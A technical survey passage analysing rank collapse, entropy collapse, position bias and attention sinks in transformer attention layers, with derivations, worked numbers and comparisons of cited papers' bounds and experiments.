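The following table applies the similarity update to 2,048 tokens with ρ = 0.1. The first three rows use Y ≈ e^((1−ρ)σ²)/n. The last two use the limit 1 − β_c/β, which is only a rough approximation at this sequence length.

| Logit standard deviation σ | β | Participation ratio Y | Average correlation after the layer |
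|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.0012 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.0037 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 7.8 | 2.82 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Raising σ from 1/3 to 1 reduces the effective number of tokens by more than half but hardly changes the result, because averaging over several hundred tokens removes their differences almost as thoroughly as averaging over two thousand.

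With a causal mask, row i has only i logits, so its threshold is √(2 ln i). This is 2.1 for the tenth token and 3.0 for the hundredth, so early tokens stop attending uniformly at smaller weights than late ones. Cosine similarity also varies between pairs of early tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt tested their formulas on a 50-layer causal model with sequences of about 200 tokens. The predictions matched the measured similarity among the last 50 tokens but not among the first 50.

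### Why large weights only replace one failure with another

Large query and key weights keep tokens distinct, but they are not a real cure for rank collapse, because each token just copies a few others determined by the random weights. This frozen state is called *entropy collapse* because the Shannon entropy of an attention row, −Σ_j P_ij ln P_ij, falls from ln n when attention is uniform to nearly zero when one token has almost all the weight.

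A skip connection helps against rank collapse by adding back each token's own vector, but it doesn't correct the attention layer's arbitrary selection of tokens. Training would have to undo this selection first, which Giorlandino and Goldt argue would take prohibitively long.

One test of this used a transformer with a single layer and a single head, trained to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. With small initial query and key weights, attention became more varied during training and the model learned. With large initial weights, attention entropy soon fell close to zero and the model learned poorly. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly relieved the problem, so the boundary between trainable and untrainable models also depends on the optimiser.

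Concentrated attention is not always harmful. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) studies a softmax attention step that uses one noisy example of a pattern to look up other stored examples of it. Among M examples of the same pattern, the logits again behave like a Random Energy Model and freeze when their standard deviation reaches about √(2 ln M). Yet on the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was highest at logit scales beyond the freezing point. In this model, concentrating on the largest logit can be useful because it belongs to the stored example most similar to the query, whereas in an untrained transformer the largest logit does not indicate similarity.

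### The 60-layer trainability diagram

Giorlandino and Goldt extend the theory from one layer to a whole network by tracking the average squared length of the tokens and the average inner product between them through each block. Attention, skip connections, normalisation and the feed-forward layer each change these averages by a known formula. Applying the formulas 60 times predicts the token similarity at the output of a 60-layer model.

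They did this for a Post-Norm model in the style of BERT, varying β and the strength α of the attention layer's skip connection, which computes αX + Attn(X). The resulting diagram has three regions:

- For β above √2, the model suffers entropy collapse at any skip strength.
- For smaller β and weak skip connections, it suffers rank collapse.
- For smaller β and strong enough skip connections, it is trainable.

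The first layer sets the limit on β because it freezes first. Its tokens are nearly perpendicular, while in later layers the tokens are more alike and the critical value is higher. The minimum α depends on the number of layers.

In a 60-layer model with small β, the measured average cosine similarity between tokens closely followed the predicted curves for several skip strengths. Each measurement was an average over ten random initialisations and ten TinyStories sequences. The predictions also fitted measurements from a 12-layer model with β = 1.8, above the critical value.

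Giorlandino and Goldt then trained models from each region, all with d = 600 and six heads:

| Region | Layers | β | Skip strength α | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trained |
| Rank collapse | 60 | about 0.02 | 1 | failed |
| Entropy collapse | 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | failed |

The first two rows differ only in α, so they are good evidence that stronger skip connections prevented the failure. The failed model had the ordinary skip strength of 1 and, according to Giorlandino and Goldt, the Hugging Face library's standard query and key initialisation. The entropy-collapse runs used only 12 layers so that rank collapse could not explain their failure. All the runs lasted one epoch on one small dataset, so they test the regions of the diagram but not the exact position of its boundaries.

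### A different threshold when logits measure similarity

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) obtain a threshold that grows like ln n instead of √(ln n). They replace the query, key and value matrices with the identity and normalise each token to length 1. The logit between two tokens is then their cosine similarity times a factor b, which they set to γ ln n.

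Suppose again that every pair of different tokens has cosine ρ. Each token's logit with itself is b, and its logit with every other token is bρ. Its own exponential is e^b = n^γ, while the other exponentials add up to about n·e^(bρ) = n^(1+γρ). The two are equal when

γ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Below this value, each token takes an almost uniform average, and without a skip connection the new cosine tends to 1. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer returns its input unchanged. At the threshold, half of each token's attention goes to itself, and the cosine changes from ρ to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), for example from 0.5 to 0.8. With a skip connection, tokens still move closer together at or below the threshold, but they no longer merge in one step.

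For n = 2,048, the critical factor b is 7.6 if the tokens are perpendicular and 15.2 if ρ = 0.5.

The all-or-nothing result depends on every pair of tokens having the same cosine. Chen and colleagues also analyse tokens whose cosines vary. If each token has a large enough group of closer neighbours, it can attend mainly to that group over an intermediate range of γ. They consider this selective attention desirable, and use it to explain why several methods for long texts multiply the logits by a power of ln n. Qwen and SSMax use ln n, while YaRN uses its square.

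The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about what a logit measures. When the query and key matrices are random and independent, a token's query has no special relation to its own key or to the keys of similar tokens. If both matrices are the identity, the logits measure similarity directly, and every token's best match is itself. Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold is the relevant one here because the query and key matrices are independent at random initialisation. Chen and colleagues object that random logits, unlike standard attention, ignore the relationship between tokens, which is a fair criticism of the Gaussian model as a description of trained transformers.

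The two thresholds are also more similar than they appear, because the largest logit grows like ln n in both. In both theories, attention stops being uniform when the largest exponential in a row becomes comparable to the sum of all the others. At the Gaussian threshold, the logits have standard deviation √(2 ln n) and the largest is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so it is about 2 ln n. The standard deviation can grow more slowly than ln n because the number of standard deviations the largest of n random draws reaches also rises with n.

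Gao and colleagues give a more general rule. If k tokens have a logit advantage Δ over the remaining n − k, they receive most of the attention weight in the row once Δ exceeds about ln(n/k). With 2,048 tokens, this threshold is 7.6 for a single token and 4.6 for a group of 20.

Training can therefore concentrate attention without making the logits larger on average. In a model that normalises queries and keys and has d_k = 128, the logits start with a standard deviation of 1, but a query that points in the same direction as a key gives a logit of √128, or 11.3. If the other 2,047 keys are perpendicular to the query, this token receives 98% of the attention.

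Gao and colleagues also show that such advantages can build up over many layers. In their model, which uses the tokens themselves as queries and keys in every layer, small groups of similar tokens attend to one another, become still more similar and eventually stop attending to the rest. This happens at a fixed logit scale, below the Gaussian threshold, if d grows with n. An untrained transformer draws new query and key matrices in each layer, so its attention does not consistently favour similar tokens.

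### Do large weights matter more than skip connections?

Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights together with skip connections. This seems to conflict with a result cited in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) that only large weights, together with skip connections, can prevent the harmful effects of rank collapse. A stronger version of the claim attributes none of the prevention to skip connections, whereas Dong and colleagues call them crucial. Whether the stronger version is true depends on what "collapse" and "large" mean.

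If collapse means that all tokens become the same vector, the claim is false. In a network with skip connections, setting every value matrix to zero makes the attention layers add nothing, so the tokens leave the network as distinct as they entered it.

This network does, however, waste its depth, and the claim holds for that problem, which is known as *layer collapse*. A deep network has layer collapse if a network with one layer computes almost the same function. For attention layers with skip connections and small value weights, the proof is short. Let M be the largest absolute value of any entry in X, and suppose that the absolute values in each column of every value matrix add up to at most η. (Here the value matrix includes the output projection.) Averaging tokens cannot produce an entry larger than M, and multiplying by a value matrix then gives entries of at most ηM. A layer with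 H heads therefore changes each entry by at most HηM. Over L layers, the total change is at most

((1 + Hη)^L − 1)M

If η is much smaller than 1/(HL), this is close to zero, and the whole network's output is nearly equal to its input. A single layer with zero value weights returns its input exactly.

The requirement that η be small is very strict. For 48 layers with four heads, η must be well below 1/192. But in a 512-by-512 matrix whose entries have the usual variance of 1/(3d), the absolute values in a column add up to about 10. The argument therefore does not show that layer collapse occurs in transformers at ordinary initialisation.

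The bound also involves only the value weights, because it holds for any attention pattern. To avoid rank collapse, however, the query and key weights must be large enough to stop attention from averaging. Larger value weights do not help, because without a skip connection they multiply all the tokens by the same factor and leave the cosines unchanged, and with one they increase the share of the averaged vectors in the sum.

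## What repeated prefix averaging does in a stack of attention layers

Suppose every layer's attention matrix is exactly C_n, and leave out skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers. After L layers, the tokens are then

X_L = C_n^L X W_1 W_2 ⋯ W_L

The weight matrices W_1 to W_L act on every token in the same way, so the power C_n^L alone determines how the tokens mix. Row i of this power gives the share of each original token in token i after L layers.

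### Three tokens by hand

In the first layer, "sat" becomes the plain mean of "the", "cat" and "sat". In the second, it becomes the mean of three vectors that are themselves means:

1/3 · [(1, 0, 0) + (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)] = (11/18, 5/18, 2/18)

"The" now supplies 61% of "sat", and the original "sat" only 11%. "The" gains because it is part of all three means, whereas "sat" is part of one.

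The next table continues the calculation. Its last column gives the token similarity, assuming the three original tokens are perpendicular and equally long. Under that assumption, the similarity starts at 1/3.

| Layers | Share of "the" in "sat" | Share of "cat" | Share of "sat" | Token similarity t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 0.98 |
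| 5 | 94% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.999 |

Without a causal mask, uniform attention collapses the tokens in one layer. Every row of the attention matrix is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so all three tokens become their mean, and further layers change nothing. With a causal mask, collapse is slower, and the tokens converge to the first token instead of the mean.

### Powers of the prefix-averaging matrix

C_n has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/n. The vector of ones has eigenvalue 1, because averaging leaves identical tokens unchanged. In the basis of eigenvectors, every other component shrinks by half or more in each layer. The first token attends only to itself, so C_n^L converges to a matrix with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere, which makes every token a copy of the first.

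Chowdhury derives an exact formula for every entry of C_n^L. For the share of the first token in the last, it gives

1 − (n − 1)/2^L + (n − 1)(n − 2)/(2 · 3^L) − …

with n terms in total. For n = 3 and L = 2, this is 1 − 1/2 + 1/9 = 11/18, as above. At large depth the terms with 3^L, 4^L and so on become negligible, so the last token's distance from full dependence on the first is about

(n − 1)/2^L

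This is also an upper bound at every depth. An integral form of Chowdhury's formula gives the distance as

1/(L − 1)! · ∫₀¹ (−ln u)^(L−1) [1 − (1 − u)^(n−1)] du

and the expression in square brackets is at most (n − 1)u. Replacing it with (n − 1)u gives exactly (n − 1)/2^L.

The bound falls below 1 only after about log₂ n layers, which is 11 for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. At that length, the first token's exact share in the last is 44% after 8 layers, 57% after 9, 78% after 11 and 98% after 16. A contribution traced backwards from the last token moves, at each layer, to a position chosen uniformly from the current prefix, which lowers the natural logarithm of the position by about 1 on average. Reaching the first token therefore takes roughly ln n layers, which is why the share passes 50% a little before log₂ n. The exact expected number of layers is 1 + H_(n−1), or 9.2 for 2,048 tokens.

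### Most tokens become alike much sooner

Two late tokens can become similar long before either becomes similar to the first token, because their prefixes overlap. If the original tokens are perpendicular and equally long, then after one layer tokens i and k, with i < k, have cosine similarity √(i/k). For positions 1,024 and 2,048 this is 0.71, and a second layer raises it to 0.95. Over all pairs in a long sequence, the average correlation ρ is 0.67 after one layer, 0.89 after two and 0.94 after three.

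The first and last of 2,048 tokens, however, have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 after one layer. The last stage of collapse, in which the whole sequence converges on its first token, takes log₂ n layers. The early tokens also explain why token similarity t is only 0.24 after one layer, when the average correlation is already 0.67. They average fewer vectors and so keep larger norms, and t weights tokens by their squared norm.

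*Transformers Are Born Biased* gives a simpler approximation for long sequences, with a gap of about 1/L² between the average cosine and 1 after L layers. After three layers this approximation gives a gap of 0.11, while the exact powers of the prefix-averaging matrix give 0.06. At any fixed sequence length, the gap eventually shrinks exponentially with depth.

### Adding a skip connection

Chowdhury models a skip connection with the matrix

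N = (1 − α)I + αC_n

where the mixing weight α is the share that comes from attention (a different α from Giorlandino and Goldt's skip strength). If the layer computes X + gC_nX for some gain g, dividing by 1 + g gives this form with α = g/(1 + g).

The eigenvalues of N are 1 − α + α/k for k = 1, …, n, so the second-largest is 1 − α/2 instead of 1/2. The upper bound on the last token's distance from the first becomes (n − 1)(1 − α/2)^L. For 2,048 tokens, this bound falls below 1 after 27 layers if α = 1/2 and after 149 layers if α = 0.1. A skip connection of fixed strength therefore delays collapse but does not prevent it.

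N^L also determines how strongly each position influences the last token. Let x = j/n be the relative position of token j. Without skip connections, the influence of position x in a long sequence, relative to an equal share for every position, is

f_L(x) = (ln(1/x))^(L−1) / (L − 1)!

With one layer, the influence profile is flat. With two, it is ln(1/x), where x is the position as a fraction of the sequence length, so it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the sequence and 0.69 at the midpoint. Further layers shift more of the influence to the beginning.

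With skip connections, a contribution can pass through attention in some layers and bypass it in others. The number r of attention layers it passes through follows a binomial distribution, so the profile is a sum of f_1, f_2, …, f_L with binomial weights. The remaining weight, (1 − α)^L, comes from bypassing attention in every layer and goes entirely to the last token.

For example, with 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and α = 0.1, the first token has 49 times an equal share of the influence, the middle token 0.46 times, the second-to-last token 0.21 times and the last token 163 times. Chowdhury calls this profile a U-shape and connects it with "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. In this model, though, influence falls steadily along the sequence and jumps only at the final position, so it is lowest at the second-to-last token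 rather than in the middle.

Chowdhury also describes the middle as a "dead zone" where influence shrinks like 1/(L − 1)!, but that rate applies only without skip connections. With them, routes that use attention exactly once contribute Lα(1 − α)^(L−1) at every position, which falls exponentially with depth, much more slowly than 1/(L − 1)!.

### The test on untrained models

Chowdhury compared this profile with one measured in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, where influence was the length of the gradient of the summed output scores at the last position with respect to each input embedding. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02, which measures how far influence would have to move along the sequence to turn one profile into the other. The strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest. Untrained GPT-2 models with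 12 and 24 layers had similar profiles.

Any profile that declines steadily and jumps at the end would have a high rank correlation, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, and the Wasserstein distance is a better test of the shape. The theory also adds the weights of different routes as if the value matrices were scalars. With independent random value matrices, the contributions of different routes point in unrelated directions, so their squared magnitudes should be added instead. This would change the heights in the profile but preserve the steady decline and the final jump.

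After pretraining, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest position was about 1,000 on 200 documents from the Natural Questions dataset. Training also added sharp local peaks, which lined up with document boundaries when Chowdhury joined several excerpts.

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that causal masking can favour early positions and that skip connections can preserve an existing preference for the end. But the architecture alone does not guarantee a U-shaped profile for every choice of weights, output and data.

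### Total mixing matters more than depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in causal attention-only networks, each token's dependence on the first token converges exponentially to 100% with depth. This holds for softmax attention in general, provided the weight matrices stay bounded. Deep trained models do not behave this way, and the paper left the discrepancy as an open problem.

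Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address it by letting the mixing weight differ between layers. Layer t has the matrix (1 − λ_t)I + λ_tA_t, where A_t is its attention matrix. Whether an infinitely deep network collapses then depends on the sum of the mixing weights λ_1 + λ_2 + …:

- If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own original vector.
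- If the sum is infinite, every token converges to the first.

The second token under prefix averaging shows why. In layer t it keeps a share 1 − λ_t/2 of its current vector and takes the rest from the first token, so its original vector retains the share

(1 − λ_1/2)(1 − λ_2/2)(1 − λ_3/2) ⋯

If every λ_t is 0.1, this product falls to zero exponentially. If λ_t = 1/t, the sum of the λ_t still diverges, but only logarithmically, and the product after L layers is about 1/√(πL), or 8% after 48 layers. If λ_t = 1/t², the sum is 1.64 and the second token keeps 36% of its original vector however many layers follow.

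For general attention, the proof replaces the weights 1/i with a lower bound ε on every permitted attention weight. Such a bound exists if the queries, keys and position terms stay bounded and the value matrices do not amplify the tokens without limit.

A real network has finitely many layers, so the size of its total mixing τ, the sum of the mixing weights, matters. Under prefix averaging, the last token's distance from the first is at most (n − 1)e^(−τ/2). This bound falls below 1 once τ exceeds 2 ln n, or about 15 for 2,048 tokens. In the 24-layer example with α = 0.1, τ is only 2.4, which is why the first token supplies 2% of the last token. Doubling the depth and halving the mixing weight keeps τ the same and hardly changes the profile.

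Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their model with the measured influence profiles of ten trained language models, for 30 combinations of model and dataset. They estimated each λ_t from the sizes of the skip and attention branches. Their model's average Wasserstein distance to the measured profile was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for a fixed mixing weight of 1/2. This is good evidence that the strength of mixing in each layer matters. However, the mixing weights came from trained models, so the comparison does not test random initialisation. It also does not establish that the weights would have a finite sum if the networks were extended.

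### Other attention masks

Collapse can happen even when some tokens cannot attend to others. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that collapse is exponential for any mask with a *centre*, a token that all the others can reach directly or through intermediate tokens. In a causal model, the first token is a centre. Many sparse masks also have one, but a mask that splits the sequence into two separate groups does not, so the groups can converge to different vectors.

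For attention without normalisation, the theorem bounds the distance from the mean row after L layers by

c(1 − ε^r)^(L/r)

where c is a constant, ε is again the smallest permitted attention weight, and r is the number of steps from the centre to the farthest token. For a full causal mask r = 1, because every token attends to the first directly. If each token attends only to itself and the 127 tokens before it, information needs 17 steps to travel from the first of 2,048 tokens to the last. The bound then falls more slowly, so Wu and colleagues argue that local attention slows collapse.

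Under uniform attention, the window delays the final stage of collapse but does not change its rate. The matrix for a window of 128 tokens has diagonal entries 1, 1/2, …, 1/128, followed by 1/128 repeated, so its second eigenvalue is 1/2, the same as for C_n. A contribution traced backwards moves about 64 positions per layer, so it takes around 32 layers to reach the first token instead of nine. The general bound is also very loose here, since for uniform causal attention over 2,048 tokens it guarantees only a factor of 0.9995 per layer, while the true eventual factor is 1/2.

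Some models let the first K tokens, such as a prompt, attend to one another and apply the causal mask only to the rest. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that later tokens then come to depend on all K of these tokens instead of only the first. If attention is uniform, the K tokens become identical after one layer and the second eigenvalue is 1/(K + 1), so collapse is faster than under a plain causal mask. As K approaches n, the behaviour approaches that of unmasked attention, which collapses in one layer.

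### Early tokens keep a larger variance

Because the variance of the attention output falls as 1/i along the sequence, prefix averaging leaves a trace of each token's position. A skip connection adds the token's own vector, which on average is perpendicular to the attention output because the value weights are random. The variance of the entries of token i after the layer is therefore

A + B/i

where A comes from the skip connection and B/i from attention.

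Chi and colleagues derived this formula for their GPT-style model and say they were the first to identify it as a hidden signal of position. Their weights and embeddings both have standard deviation 0.02, which gives A = 0.0004 and B = 0.094. The first token then has 162 times the variance of the 512th. This ratio is large because the embeddings are small compared with the attention output, and larger embeddings would reduce it.

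To test whether the signal is usable, Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into an untrained network without position encodings, froze its weights and trained a small classifier to predict each token's position. In sequences of 512 tokens, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The classifier did better, and its error fell as the network got deeper. Normalisation does not erase the signal, because it gives the token vectors equal length without changing the proportion of each that comes from attention.

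In an encoder such as BERT, which has no causal mask, the variance is the same at every position. Chi and colleagues use this to explain why BERT, unlike GPT-style models, fails to train without position encodings.

Positions differ less as tokens become more alike. With a participation ratio of 1/i, the earlier formula for the squared length of an average becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)/i, which does not depend on i when ρ = 1.

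### From larger variance to attention sinks

In many trained language models, the first token is an *attention sink*, meaning that later tokens give it a large share of their attention even when its content is irrelevant. Chowdhury attributes sinks to the growing influence of early tokens under repeated averaging, but influence differs from attention weight. In a stack of prefix averages over n tokens, the first token comes to dominate the last one even though the last token gives it only 1/n of its attention in every layer.

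The first token's larger variance offers a more direct explanation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the process in the trained model Llama-2-7B, where the sink appears in the second layer. Because the first token does not average over others, its attention output varies more than later tokens' outputs. A few neurons with unusually large weights in the next feed-forward layer respond strongly to this token and make a few of its entries very large. After normalisation, these entries largely determine the token's key, and many queries in the next attention layer align with it.

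Two interventions support this account. Li and colleagues turned the token at index 10 into a new sink either by stopping it from attending to earlier tokens or by magnifying the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the vector's length alone is not the cause. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise finds that a sink token's hidden state has a much larger variance than those of other tokens, although its value vector has a much smaller one.

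These interventions used a trained model, so they do not show that the difference present at initialisation causes sinks to form. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tests this by training 12-layer Llama-style models from scratch with one of two corrections. Multiplying the attention output at position i by √i made sinks less common, and multiplying it by √(i/T), where T is the maximum sequence length, almost eliminated them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of prediction error, was 21.95 with the first correction and 21.02 with the second, close to the baseline of 21.33.

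Both corrections equalise the variance across positions, but they scale the attention output differently. With T = 2,048, the second correction shrinks the first token's attention output by a factor of 45, while the first correction leaves it unchanged. Since the two corrections don't work equally well, the size of the attention output seems to matter as well as the unequal variance.

Li and colleagues instead applied RMSNorm to the output of each attention head. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed attention sinks and lowered the average validation loss over four training runs from 2.78 to 2.74. RMSNorm equalises the scale of the outputs across heads as well as across positions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to its effect across positions alone.

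## General bounds on collapse in networks made only of attention

Powers of C_n describe attention that averages exactly, whatever the tokens contain. Real attention matrices depend on the tokens, and without a causal mask this makes collapse much faster. Dong and colleagues proved the first bound that accounts for this dependence.

### Why each layer cubes the differences between tokens

Take one attention head without a causal mask, and write each token as x_i = m + r_i, where m is the mean row and r_i is the token's difference from it. With M short for W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_k, the logit has four terms:

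a_ij = m M mᵀ + r_i M mᵀ + m M r_jᵀ + r_i M r_jᵀ

The first two terms do not depend on j, so they cancel in the softmax. The third depends on j but not on i, so it affects every row of the attention matrix equally. If the fourth term were zero, all rows of P would equal a single row q. This row need not be uniform, but every token would receive the same weighted average, so one layer would make all tokens identical.

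Only the fourth term makes the rows of P differ, and it contains the differences twice. If every r_i is halved, this term becomes four times smaller. The differences then enter a third time. Row i of P and the row q both sum to one, so the shared part m drops out when we compare their outputs:

Σ_j (P_ij − q_j) x_j = Σ_j (P_ij − q_j) r_j

Halving the differences in the input shrinks the differences in the output by a factor of about eight. Classical theorems on products of matrices whose rows sum to one give only ordinary exponential convergence, because the matrices do not depend on what they multiply.

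### The theorem and its condition

Dong and colleagues consider L layers with H heads each and no skip connections. Let R_L be the matrix of token differences after L layers. They measure its size by ‖R‖, here the square root of the largest column sum of absolute values times the largest row sum. For every head in every layer, they require

(largest column sum of W_Q W_Kᵀ) · ‖W_V W_O‖ ≤ β

where the column sum again uses absolute values. The theorem is then

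‖R_L‖ ≤ (4βH/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖R_0‖^(3^L)

The bound for a single layer is ‖R_new‖ ≤ c‖R‖³ with c = 4βH/√d_k, where the factor H comes from adding up the heads' worst cases. Applying this L times raises c to the power 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−1), which is (3^L − 1)/2. If we multiply both sides by √c, the result is easier to read:

√c‖R_L‖ ≤ (√c‖R_0‖)^(3^L)

The bound guarantees collapse only if √c‖R_0‖ is below 1. If this quantity starts at 0.9, the bound shrinks doubly exponentially, to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 over four layers. If it starts at 1.1, the bound grows with each layer.

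The condition Dong and colleagues emphasise, 4βH < √d_k, ensures only that c is below 1, so the bound guarantees collapse only if the input differences are also small. Later papers sometimes omit this second requirement. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) gives the bound as (4β)^(3^L) times the initial distance, without the cubed distance, H or √d_k. That version would guarantee collapse from any input once β is below 1/4, but the theorem does not.

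The proof also relies on assumptions that the theorem does not state, although the cubic mechanism still holds after correcting for them. One step replaces e^x with 1 + 2x, which is an upper bound only for x between 0 and about 1.26, so the relevant logit differences must be small. Another step, for the column sums, requires q to be close to uniform; otherwise the bound needs an extra factor of n times the largest weight in q. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) quotes the single-head theorem with an additional factor that depends on the attention weights.

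### Does ordinary initialisation satisfy the condition?

The 48-layer model of Wang and colleagues has d = 512, four heads of width 128 and weights of variance 1/(3d). Each entry of W_Q W_Kᵀ is a sum of 128 products, so its standard deviation is √128/1,536, or 0.0074. The absolute values in a column of 512 such entries add up to about 3. The same holds for W_V W_O, so β is about 9 and c is about 13.

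The theorem requires c‖R_0‖² to be below 1, but the size of the input pushes it far above that. For 2,048 random tokens whose entries have variance 1, the absolute values in a column sum to about 1,630 and those in a row to about 410. This gives ‖R_0‖² ≈ 670,000 and c‖R_0‖² ≈ 8.5 million. The excess grows with model size because c grows like √(dH).

Attention-only encoders collapse anyway. The bound allows for the case where all the terms in a sum have the same sign, whereas random terms mostly cancel. If the logits are small and the token differences are perpendicular, the typical result of one layer is

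1 − ρ_new ≈ σ²(1 − ρ)³ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Since 1 − ρ measures squared differences, cubing it also cubes the differences. For 128 perpendicular tokens and σ = 1/3, 1 − ρ falls from 1 to about 0.1 after one layer, to the order of 10⁻⁶ after two and 10⁻²⁰ after three. The last two figures are rough because the differences do not stay perpendicular.

Experiments also show that the condition is much stricter than necessary. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and fed them 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. The distance from identical rows, relative to the size of the whole matrix, fell rapidly in all three models before and after training.

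The size of the weights does seem to matter, though. In another experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained to predict two points moving along circular arcs, and its predictions were then repeatedly fed back into it. Without skip connections or feed-forward layers, the two predicted points merged in a model of width 32. At width 128, where β is larger, the convergence was hardly visible.

Measuring matrices by their largest singular value gives a much tighter bound. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) uses this norm to prove a similar cubic bound for attention matrices whose columns also sum to one, with an extra factor of 1/√n in the constant. For one head of width 512 and the same weight variance, the quantity that must be below 1 is about 4.5 instead of several million. However, the proof assumes that the largest singular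 value of the logit matrix is far below 1, and for 2,048 random tokens it is at least 30.

### The cubic rate does not apply to causal attention

The cubic argument fails for a causal mask. Even if all logits are equal, the rows of the attention matrix P differ, because each token averages over a prefix of a different length. As tokens become more similar, P approaches C_n, whose second eigenvalue of 1/2 limits the eventual rate of collapse to a factor of two per layer. The doubly exponential result therefore applies only to encoders. Causal attention-only models collapse at an ordinary exponential rate, as in the mask theorem of Wu and colleagues.

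### Paths through the network

Dong and colleagues also introduced a way to take a multi-head network apart. Substituting each layer's sum over heads, Σ_h P_h X W_h, into the next and multiplying out gives one term for every way of choosing a head in each layer:

X_L = Σ (P_{h_L} ⋯ P_{h_1}) X (W_{h_1} ⋯ W_{h_L})

A *path* is a choice of one head in each layer. A network with 48 layers and four heads per layer has 4^48 paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Along each path, the product of attention matrices has rows that sum to one, so the path mixes tokens as a single-head network would. Every attention matrix depends on the combined output of all heads in earlier layers, so the paths are not independent networks.

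The decomposition becomes more useful when the network has skip connections, since a path can then bypass any layer. The number of paths that pass through attention in exactly l layers is

(L choose l) · H^l

With skip connections, one path bypasses every layer and carries the original tokens to the output. Dong and colleagues suggest that such short paths prevent collapse. They could not prove a useful general bound for this case, because their upper bound does not tend to zero and a tight lower bound remained an open problem.

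Short paths are a small minority, since with four heads per layer the average path uses four fifths of the layers. Dong and colleagues tested whether short paths nevertheless account for most of a network's performance, using trained six-layer models on three tasks. They sampled paths at random and measured how well each set performed without the rest of the network. Paths through a single layer reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising random labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding which points lie on a convex hull. Longer paths did little better than guessing. This supports the view of a transformer as a collection of shallow networks, but training had optimised the sum of all paths, so a long path that fails alone may still improve the sum.

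### A shared leading eigenvector

Yu and Zhang keep the skip connection and study how one encoder layer changes token similarity. The layer computes

Y = X + g·PXW

where the entries of W are random with variance 1/d and the gain g sets the weight of attention. Since every row of P sums to one, the vector of ones is an eigenvector of every attention matrix, always with eigenvalue 1.

A stack of attention-only layers can be compared to the power method, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. Each multiplication makes the leading direction grow relative to all others until it dominates. Attention matrices change from layer to layer, but they share a leading eigenvector, so the same direction keeps growing relative to the others. The rate depends on the *spectral gap*, the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the rest.

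To turn this into a rate, split ‖X‖² into the part S that lies in the mean row and the remainder D, so that t = S/(S + D). The random matrix W has mean zero, so on average the squared size of the attention output simply adds to that of the skip connection. If the columns of P also sum to one, attention leaves the mean row unchanged, and the expected values satisfy

S_new = (1 + g²)S

D_new ≤ (1 + g²δ²)D

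Here δ is the largest singular value of (I − Π)P, which is the most by which attention can stretch the differences between tokens. In general the columns do not sum to one, and attention also changes the mean row by mixing in some of these differences. Yu and Zhang call the relative size of this change ω. Their theorem requires ω + δ < 1 and a large enough d, along with a mild technical condition. The expected value of (1 − t)/(1 − t_new) is then at least

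1 + g²[(1 − ω)² − δ²]/(1 + g²δ²) · t

For nearly uniform attention and g = 1, both δ and ω are close to zero. S then doubles in each layer while D stays the same. Once t is close to 1, the gap 1 − t halves with every layer.

Yu and Zhang describe this as escalation "at a linear rate", which in numerical analysis means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The gap to 1 therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, by a factor of about a thousand over ten layers. This is still far slower than cubic collapse, because the skip connection carries the differences forward without shrinking them.

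They tested the theory on an untrained vision transformer with 20 blocks, d = 512 and eight heads, using 64 random tokens. Perpendicular tokens start with S/D = 1/63. If this ratio doubles in each block, t reaches 0.94 after ten blocks and 0.998 after fifteen. Averaged over 50 initialisations, attention with its skip connection roughly doubled the ratio from the first block onwards, and t approached its maximum before block 15. The other operations in the block had almost no effect.

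A further test with 1,000 draws of W compared the measured growth with two estimates. The simpler one replaces the factor in front of t with (1 − |λ₂|²)/(1 + |λ₂|²), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of P in absolute value. This estimate is theoretically justified only for symmetric attention matrices, but it was closer to the measurements than the guaranteed bound.

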